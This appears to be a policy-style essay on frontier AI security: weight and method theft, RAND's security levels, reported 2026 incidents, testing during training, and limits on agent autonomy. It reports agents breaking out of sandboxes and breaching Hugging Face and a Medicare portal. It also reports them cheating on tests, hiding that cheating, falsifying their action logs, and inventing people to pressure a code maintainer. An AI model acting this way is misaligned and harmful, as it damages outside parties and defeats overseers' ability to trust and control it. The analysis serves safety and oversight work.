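A thief who steals weights gets one model, and its advantage fades as rivals catch up, which took only months for Mythos Preview. Training methods stay useful for longer, because the thief can use them in every later model and combine them with methods of their own.

Better methods account for a large part of AI progress. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year from methods alone. A rival who stole several years' worth of these methods could skip much of the research. It would still need chips, data and time to train a model, so stolen methods are a less immediate danger than stolen weights, though a longer-lasting one.

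Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Some can be conveyed in a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain a company's methods, and the experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers could often succeed by exploiting people. Employees may also reveal a method by accident at a conference or a party. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China (Fortune, 2024).

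The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. This slows research because colleagues can no longer discuss everything. To protect methods from the most capable states, a company might need isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on its researchers' travel and communications. The company also has to secure its weights, since they can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

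Withholding a model does little to protect the methods behind it, because the people who trained it still know those methods. A developer that keeps training stronger models also keeps producing methods worth stealing.

### RAND's five security levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to gain access to weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. One of the cheaper tools was a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacks each should probably defeat.

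| Level | Attacks it should probably defeat | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort | Professional hackers working alone, and skilled groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
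| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Many intelligence agencies and state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The best-resourced agencies, when they want this target above almost any other |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. At SL2 the company keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them, and tracks every copy. RAND warns that SL2 doesn't cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks at that level. At SL3 the company cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and requires several people to approve sensitive access. Staff run the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy. At SL4 the company isolates the storage, bans personal devices nearby, and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave. This limit works well because the weights fill terabytes, while the model's answers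 are mostly text and need little bandwidth.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn the top level into a detailed standard for data centres. It assumes attackers with the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. The standard is so new that no developer can have worked to it for long. SecurityWeek, reporting on the 2024 study, noted RAND's doubt that current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet. Many agents do this, so a developer aiming for the top level may have to give up some of its model's most useful abilities.

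RAND based the levels on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often a company at each level would lose its weights. The experts agreed much more about what criminals could do than about what states could. RAND suspected its estimates for states were too low, because most state operations never become public. It also designed the levels around human attackers, so a developer worried about self-exfiltration also needs limits on the model itself.

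### What developers disclose about their security

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have said publicly in 2026 which of RAND's levels they meet. Lisa Thiergart, an outside specialist in AI security, said in the talk *Security* that the developers' current level was "not publicly stated anywhere". She also said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that did this would not meet SL2.

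METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the published safety policies of 12 companies in December 2025 and found that all except that of the South Korean company Naver covered the security of weights. Eight policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy required suitable security controls during development for any model that crossed its "High" threshold for dangerous capability, but safeguards against misuse could wait until deployment. Above the "Critical" threshold, it required safeguards during development even if OpenAI did not plan to release the model.

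On paper, that addresses much of METR's earlier objection that developers were leaving their checks until just before release. But METR was comparing documents, and a commitment to "appropriate security controls" doesn't specify which attackers those controls would stop. Companies also revise these policies, so the December 2025 wording may no longer apply.

Developers have a good reason not to publish details of their security. A company that announced it had reached only SL2 would be telling criminal groups that they had a fair chance of stealing its weights. But it could let outside testers examine its defences in confidence and publish only whether it had met its target level. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded external team that has access to the company's designs and code and also tests what an insider could do. Anyone relying on the result should ask whether the team examined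 checkpoints and research copies or only the servers that handle customer requests, and whether it finished before the latest training run began.

### The intrusion at Anthropic and the arrest at OpenAI

Two events in October 2026 gave outsiders some evidence of how secure the leading companies are, though no one reported that weights had been taken in either case.

On 26 October the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency had founded the start-up months before. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers test its systems and report what they find. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software for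 sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts, and internal messages that discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems but said it had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic had cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had taken as little data as possible, as good practice requires.

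If Cathedral held back in this way, its agents' failure to reach the weights is weak evidence that a determined thief would also have failed. The case does show that suppliers can be an easier way in than the company's own software. At SL3, RAND expects suppliers' security to match the company's own. The messages and transcripts might have interested someone looking for training methods, and a spy could use pay details to decide whom to bribe. Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. That is mildly reassuring, but RAND notes that the most persistent attackers usually go undetected for years.

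The OpenAI case involved an insider. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that OpenAI found a hidden recorder plugged into the back of a television on 30 September. The company used its own models to help trace the device, fired an engineer and called in the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors say security cameras showed him near the conference room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

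He had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting conversations. A judge granted him $1 million bail on 24 November. The judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had found no new evidence that he stole trade secrets, and prosecutors replied that they were still investigating, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). The trial is due to begin in January.

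Nobody has proved the charge. Even if it is true, a microphone could record executives discussing research plans and methods, but it couldn't copy the weights, which take up several terabytes. OpenAI says it found the device within days of someone planting it, which suggests that its physical security was working fairly well, although that person had got into a room reserved for executives.

Some attacks fail at an earlier stage. In 2024 a group that OpenAI suspected was based in China posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to the company's staff. OpenAI said its filters stopped the messages before they reached any work inbox (Fortune, 2024). The public record of attempts is too sparse to show how often they succeed, so estimates of the yearly risk of theft are largely guesswork.

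### How the risk adds up over years and developers

Even a small yearly risk becomes substantial if a developer holds valuable weights for several years, or if several developers do. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

If a developer has a 3% chance each year of having its best model's weights stolen, its chance of getting through three years without a theft is 0.97³, or about 91%. That leaves about a 9% chance of at least one theft. If four developers each face the same annual risk, and thefts are independent, the chance that all four get through three years without a theft is 0.97¹² (four developers times three years), or about 69%. The chance of at least one theft is then about 31%.

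The risks would not be fully independent in practice. If all four used the same supplier's software, one flaw could expose them all. The chance of at least one theft would then be below 31%, but a successful thief might take several models at once.

A joint project of several states could reduce the number of targets from four to one, but only if the four developers stopped training comparable models and gave up or deleted the ones they had. The project could also spend the developers' combined security budgets on protecting one site.

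| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Yearly chance of theft | Chance of at least one theft in three years |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 3% | 9% |
| Four independent developers | 3% each | 31% |
| Joint project with better security | 1% | 3% |
| Joint project that attracts far more attacks | 11.5% | 31% |

In this example, the joint project is less likely to suffer a theft than the four developers combined as long as its yearly risk stays below about 11.5%. That leaves a lot of room for extra attacks, but every state outside the project would have a reason to make the project its top target, so the project would probably need SL5. A theft could also do more harm, because the thief would get the best model in the world, perhaps along with the pooled methods of all the project's members, rather than a model that three other developers can roughly match.

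The members might not trust each other either. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes a military takeover, and the country that hosted the data centre would be well placed to attempt one, so other members might demand their own copies as insurance. If four states each held a copy with a 3% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be back at 31%.

### Does withholding release make theft less likely?

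Withholding a model can make its weights easier to protect. RAND considered five settings in which a company must protect a model: training, research, internal deployment, a public service, and copies that other organisations run on their own premises. A developer that releases nothing avoids the last two. It needs fewer copies in fewer data centres, and outsiders can't send the model millions of requests to imitate it. RAND also notes that a public service must be online at all times, which makes the model hard to isolate.

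This advantage shrinks as staff use the model more widely. Suppose its weights fill 2 terabytes. If only about 50 researchers use it, hardware might limit all outgoing data to 10 kilobytes a second, which is enough for their text. A thief who took over the whole connection would need more than six years to copy the weights. If the company instead runs 10,000 agents on the model, it might need to allow 2 megabytes a second, and the same theft would take less than 12 days. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a company can withhold a model from the public and still gain little security.

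But withholding a model can also make it a more attractive target, since rivals can no longer buy access to it or learn from its answers. RAND notes that when many attackers try, the chance that at least one succeeds rises, even if each attempt is unlikely to work. Suppose a released model attracts three serious attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, so the yearly risk of theft is about 3%. If withholding the model cuts the chance per attempt to 0.5% but raises the number of attempts to ten, the yearly risk rises to about 5%.

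METR conceded that hiding a model's existence would discourage some attempts to steal it, but the leading companies have mostly lost that protection. After the Axios report in November and the mathematical proofs, any intelligence agency knows that Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models than the ones they sell.

Withholding a model probably helps against criminals and careless partners, who depend on easy access. It probably helps much less against a state that has made the model a priority, and may even attract one. The evidence is too weak to say which effect is larger for a given company. A theft might also be more damaging if the model had never been released, because nobody else outside the company would have used or prepared for the capability the thief gained.

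A developer that says it is withholding a model for security should at least be able to show that, since deciding to withhold it, it has reduced the number of copies, the number of people with access and the rate at which data can leave. If thousands of employees and agents still use the model every day, the developer has kept most of the exposure and given people more reason to steal the model. It should then reduce that exposure before starting a run that will produce an even more valuable model.

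## Testing during training and before staff use the model

Securing the weights keeps other people from running a model, but the developer runs it during training and tests, where it acts many times before anyone decides whether staff may use it. In the summer of 2026, some of those actions reached other people's computers.

### Why training and testing count as use

During reinforcement learning, a model may have to repair a program or fill in a spreadsheet, which requires a computer, software to install and sometimes web access. Developers run these tasks in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to stop an agent from affecting anything outside them. If a sandbox has a flaw or is connected wrongly, the agent can affect real systems while the developer thinks it is only practising.

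Tests carry the same risk, and often more, and may be the most dangerous use of a model. To measure the most a model can do, testers usually switch off the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during one hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

Sometimes the gap is a simple mistake. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by one of its partners. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it to the internet. OpenAI disclosed a similar error by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to the news agency AAP.

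### Three incidents in the summer of 2026

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. On 8 May it unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent had no permitted way to open. The agent kept trying and attempted to get online. Over the following weeks, agents that should have been isolated from one another began to exchange notes, and some reached the internet.

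A team inside OpenAI saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In early July the agents' activity disabled a shared system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, although the people leading its response had not yet realised that agents were communicating.

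In ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software in a specified way and bring back a code as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

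Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, after agents had spent most of a week breaking into OpenAI's research systems too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale while the tests were running, played a smaller part.

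METR's counts are better supported than the account of the earlier signs in training. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, but there was so much text that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't run the main model. The earlier signs and the performance of OpenAI's safeguards were outside the agreed scope, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

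METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the attack was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it.

The Medicare incident began on 19 June, Australian time, when an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to trace what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It waited until 10 September to email the responsible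 agency, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see the message until the next day.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

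The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) happened between 25 and 28 July, while AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. So 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, included unauthorised actions. That rate is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused what it had left behind.

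In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, and AISI made the incidents public on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*.

| Incident | Status of the model | Known harm | When those affected learned of the AI's role | When the public did |
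|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Mainly an unreleased prototype, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | Theft of credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories | 20 July (9 days after the start) | 21 July (10 days) |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Internal agent without the usual public safeguards | Access to non-public data and program files, with no sign of access to patient records | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
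| AISI test, 25–28 July | Mythos 5 (limited access) and GPT-5.6 Sol (public), both without filters | None found | By 4 August | 4 August (10 days) |

Only the Hugging Face prototype was certainly unreleased. The Medicare agent was internal, but OpenAI may since have released the model behind it. AISI tested models that some or all customers could already use, but it tested them in a form that nobody could buy. A ban on release would not have prevented the two OpenAI incidents, and it would have prevented AISI's only if it had also barred government testers.

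There are probably more cases. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, so developers that don't search theirs may have had incidents they don't know about.

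### Does it matter that the damage was small?

As far as anyone knows, none of the three incidents did great damage. The conditions were unusual, because the agents lacked normal safeguards and some had impossible tasks. Common Dreams quoted two experts who said the Hugging Face breach was less severe than a plane crash but still serious and costly, and who doubted it would be the worst.

But the developers' precautions deserve little of the credit. Hugging Face, the victim, cut the agents off, and many of the agents' runs had ended the day before, for reasons METR couldn't establish. In the British case a maintainer happened to be careful, and AISI acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and that only human vigilance prevented them. The agents also had modest goals, either a better test score or figures on medical spending.

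The same conduct from a stronger model could do much more harm, because the model would probably find more flaws, deceive people more convincingly and keep its access for longer. Tighter sandboxes will help, but researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

This argument assumes that stronger models will behave the same way, but they may not. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. Some agents refused to join the July attack. However, METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already on the message board quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A developer should want evidence that its next model behaves better before relying on that improvement.

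### Checks before, during and after a run

Testing should begin before the training run starts, with the forecast that METR asked for in 2025. The developer can use its earlier models and the computing power it plans to use to estimate what the new model will probably be able to do and the most it might plausibly do. The higher estimate should determine how strong the sandboxes, monitoring and weight security need to be before the run starts.

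The forecast should cover the tests as well. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification each time it allows such access.

Testers should also check that the tasks can be solved. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing broken tasks takes little effort but is only a partial fix, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

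During training, the developer should test saved checkpoints at set intervals for conduct as well as ability. OpenAI's later review found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more frequent over a training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. If staff had measured those rates every week, they would probably have seen the problem before giving the model a hacking test.

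Between tests, the developer needs monitoring that can interrupt an agent. OpenAI already had AI monitors reading the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors knowing how this breach had happened, so they might take longer to detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

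Monitoring also requires intelligible reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told the senators that one OpenAI model produced partly unintelligible reasoning last year, and that researchers have no reliable solution. Testers also cannot simply trust an agent's record of its own actions. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Developers should keep a separate log that the agent cannot access.

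Before most staff get the model, the developer should test the finished version, because later training may have changed its abilities and behavior. A few testers can first measure its full ability without safeguards, in the most isolated environment the company has. They should then test it with the tools and permissions that employees will give it. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came at the right point, but a day is short. METR's investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to get a fairly complete picture of one week's activity.

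Testing achieves little unless a bad result stops the run. Before the run, the developer should write down which results will stop it, who can order the stop and who must approve a restart. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether their findings were serious enough to stop the test. They would have stopped it two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face if a rule had required ending the test after any unapproved contact between isolated agents.

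OpenAI has since introduced a rule of this kind. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a run. False alarms will waste expensive computing time, so managers will be tempted to define "most severe" narrowly, which would make the rule less useful.

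### How far apart the tests can be

A model keeps improving between tests, so the developer has to stop before the measured result reaches the limit. One common measure of ability is task length, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated in November 2026 that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, so over a six-week gap the growth factor is:

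2^(1.38 / 3.6) ≈ 1.30

That is growth of about 30%, so a model that can handle 20-hour tasks at one test could handle 26-hour tasks by the next.

Suppose a developer believes its safeguards are adequate for models that can handle tasks of up to 40 hours. If it waits for a test to show 40 hours, the model may have passed the limit weeks before. To stay within the limit for the whole six weeks, it must stop once a test shows 40 / 1.30, or about 31 hours. The table gives the stopping point for other gaps, and for a model that improves much faster, doubling every month. The 40-hour limit and the monthly doubling are invented.

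| Time between tests | Stop at this result if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Stop at this result if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 38 hours | 34 hours |
| 2 weeks | 37 hours | 29 hours |
| 6 weeks | 31 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 weeks | 24 hours | 6 hours |

The faster rate is worth considering because METR's figure measures progress from one model to the next over many months, and a model may improve much more quickly within a single training run. A developer can estimate the rate within a run from its own checkpoints. Testing after a fixed amount of training computation may work better than testing after a fixed number of weeks.

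The margin also has to cover errors in the test. If the true task length could be 1.5 times the measured one, the combined factor over six weeks is 1.30 × 1.5, or about 1.95, so the developer should stop when the measured length reaches about 20 hours, half the limit. Slow analysis also requires a larger margin. If testers need two weeks to produce a result, the model has had eight weeks to improve before anyone can act on it, and its task length has grown by more than 40%.

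Task length is only a rough guide to danger, and a model's conduct can worsen at a different pace from the growth in task length. OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission less than seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that tests every six weeks could miss most of such a change, so it needs to monitor conduct continuously even if it tests ability less often.

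### Which companies test before wide internal use

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compiled answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. It asked whether outside safety tests had come before or after broad internal deployment, and it recorded answers from three companies. One had completed the tests before deployment and another after. The third had completed the tests on hacking, scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes) and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as being in a test) before deployment.

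The companies' requirements for internal use varied just as widely. One had no formal risk management for it, while another required as much as for external release. OpenAI chose none of the standard options. It cited its rule on safeguards for models that had reached the "Critical" level or that it expected to reach it, and said it had no such model yet.

That threshold was probably too high to help in July. OpenAI has since said that its later Astra-class models may have Critical hacking ability, but it has not said so of the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, the requirement extends to every use with tools. This improves on its 2025 answer because monitoring now starts well below the Critical level. OpenAI also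 paused some of its training while it made these changes.

In February 2026, three months after the survey, Anthropic introduced its alignment review before wide staff use. Since the summer it has also searched old test transcripts for other cases in which Claude reached the internet, and found none as serious as the four it already knew about.

Google has changed most clearly in the access it gives outsiders. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used them. xAI and Z.ai were not among them. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses each company as a whole, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything. This partly meets Hobbhahn's request for independent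 testing throughout development. But a periodic assessment may come weeks after employees have started using a new model, so a company still needs its own test that the model must pass before they use it.

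## Limiting what the model may do on its own

Once a new model has passed its tests and staff may use it, the developer has to decide how much it may do without asking anyone. Each permission is separate, so the developer can grant some and refuse others rather than making a single choice between a chatbot and an agent.

### The permissions that make up autonomy

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says that a system's ability to act as an agent depends on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, meaning the actions open to it. Training largely determines the first two, but the developer can still change the system's affordances after a training run has ended by changing its permissions.

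Tools are software that the model can call, such as a search engine, a file editor or a program that runs code. A developer can limit the model by withholding individual tools, but this stops working once the model has a tool that runs any code it writes, because it can then write substitutes for most of the others. A developer that allows this should restrict the computer that runs the code rather than rely on a list of approved tools.

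Internet access gives an agent considerable reach. Bengio and colleagues point to what human hackers achieve online, and note that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. Even an agent that may only read web pages can send data out by including it in the address of a page it requests. Limiting the agent to a short list of approved sites is safer. Blocking access is also much easier than finding out afterwards which agents had it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search of its old records for such access covered roughly 481 million transcripts.

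Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let software into other systems. An agent that uses an engineer's account can reach everything the engineer can, including systems unrelated to the task. The developer can instead issue the agent a credential that gives access to only one system and expires when the task ends.

The length of unsupervised work is harder to limit sensibly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. An agent may finish such a task much sooner than a person would, so even if someone checks on it every two hours, it could do several days' worth of human work between checks. A cap on the number of actions is probably more useful than a cap on hours. The developer should also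 clear the agent's workspace between sessions, because notes left in a file can carry a plan from one session to the next.

Permission to start other agents multiplies the effect of every other permission the developer has granted. If each agent may start five others, a single agent can lead to 125 in the third generation alone. A fixed limit on the total number of agents prevents this. The developer also needs a rule that an agent can't give another agent permissions that it lacks itself.

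Permission to change code or training jobs probably has the most lasting effects of any permission an AI company can give an agent. Changed code keeps running after the agent has stopped, and it may run with more authority than the agent had. A change to a training job can alter the next model. At a minimum, a person should review such changes before they take effect, and no agent should be able to edit the software that enforces its own limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists measures that can block an internal agent's action before it happens, including reviews of proposed code changes, sandboxes, and classifiers. The report treats these separately from monitoring after the event, which can only limit the damage.

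### One software task under three settings

Suppose an engineer has to replace an outdated encryption library in a company's billing program, a job that would take 16 hours without AI. The numbers in this example are invented.

If the model may only give advice, the engineer asks it what to change, makes the edits and runs the tests. That takes 8 hours. If the model may act but needs approval for each action, it works for an hour and takes 120 actions. The engineer spends 90 seconds checking each one, 3 hours in all, and another hour reviewing the result. If the model may act freely within limits, the engineer spends 15 minutes setting the limits, leaves it to work for an hour, then spends an hour reviewing the result.

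| Setting | Engineer's time | Engineer's time saved | Time until finished | Harm it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | Bad advice that the engineer follows |
| Approval of each action | 4 hours | 12 hours | 5 hours | Any harmful action that the engineer mistakes for a harmless one |
| Free action within limits | 1 hour 15 minutes | 14 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | Anything the limits allow before someone notices |

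The danger of letting an agent act freely depends almost entirely on the limits placed on it. If it has only a copy of the program, with no internet access and no key to the live billing system, the worst it can do in that hour is ruin the copy or write bad code, which the engineer may catch in the review. If it also has a key to the live system, it could wipe customers' records in seconds, and the review would come too late. An agent working freely on an isolated copy may well be safer than one that needs approval for each action but has a key to the live system.

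Approval also has weaknesses. An engineer who gets bored and spends only 10 seconds on each of the 120 actions adds 20 minutes of review. The task then finishes in 2 hours 20 minutes, just 5 minutes slower than with free action, but the checks are worth very little. Even a careful engineer can miss a harm that takes several steps. They might see nothing wrong when one action copies a list of customers into a folder of test files, or when another uploads that folder to an outside service 50 actions later.

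Careful approval also becomes impractical at scale. A company that ran 10,000 tasks like this one every day would need 30,000 hours of checking a day, or 3,750 engineers each checking for eight hours.

It would be better to let the agent work freely on the copy and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data outside, deleting records or putting new code into the live system. If there are five of these and the engineer spends 5 minutes on each, the task takes 2 hours 40 minutes. The engineer gives the dangerous steps more than three times as much attention as under blanket approval and finishes in about half the time. However, someone has to identify the dangerous actions in advance, and a capable agent may find one that nobody thought of.

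### Why withheld autonomy is easy to restore

Refusing a model autonomy limits the software and permissions around it but doesn't change the model. A competent programmer needs only an afternoon to write basic software that lets the model act on its own. Even without that software, a person can do the same job by hand by asking the model what to do, doing it, and reporting the result back.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a bad actor could ask their proposed non-agentic AI how to achieve some goal, act on the answer, and keep telling it what happened. They conclude that such a system would need technical guardrails, security and legal rules.

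A limit on a model's autonomy is only as strong as the developer's control over the people with access to the model. An executive can decide to lift it, and an employee with the right access can bypass it. If the model had not been trained, anyone who wanted it would first need the chips, data and months to train it.

A developer could try to strengthen the restriction by leaving out the training that makes a model good at long tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this is hard because training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven and more like agents, whether or not anyone wants that. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model had tools, so the example is weaker evidence about one that only answers questions. But if skill at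 hard problems and skill at acting come from much the same training, a developer can't limit a model's skill at acting without losing some of its skill at hard problems.

Simple internal rules can at least slow the granting of new permissions to a model. A company could require two people from different teams to approve each new permission and make every permission expire unless someone renews it. These rules guard against haste and a single careless employee, but they would not stop managers who are determined to give the model more autonomy.

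Limiting models to advice creates a further problem if the developer keeps training them. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that language models used only as tools could "provide an accelerant for when agentic-AIs do arrive". If a company let its models only advise for two years while they grew much stronger, and then changed its mind, it would immediately have agents far more capable than any it had learned to supervise. The essay suggests that people might therefore want to speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools that plan. That doesn't follow if the developer can slow both, and faster work on agents would bring forward the danger it is meant to reduce. But the warning itself seems right, and it is a reason to grant permissions gradually, as each model proves reliable, and to avoid training models far beyond what the developer is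 willing to let them do.

### Do agents outcompete tools?

A developer that withholds autonomy also has to resist pressure to grant it. The best-known account of that pressure is a reply to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the early 2010s, Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. He argued that most software already separates working out the best action from carrying it out, so programmers can have it display the answer without acting on it. He called this kind of AI a tool, as opposed to an agent, and expected it to be extraordinarily useful and far safer.

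Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since updated) argues that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs for two reasons.

One is economic. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, holds that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slower parts take up more of the total time. If human oversight accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, even a perfect program can at most halve that time. In the billing example, suppose a new model does its own hour of work in 6 minutes. The job then takes 1 hour 21 minutes if the model acts freely, a cut of 40%, but still more than 4 hours if a person approves each action, a cut of only 18%. The faster the model gets, the more approval slows the job relative to free action. Gwern adds that the person may eventually make the results worse. In a form of chess that paired people with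 computers, the computers improved until human errors as trivial as a slip of the mouse decided games.

The other reason is that being able to act can make a system more intelligent. It can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment to settle a question, look something up, or spend longer on a hard problem. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent can always do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent that declines to act is a tool. This holds if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

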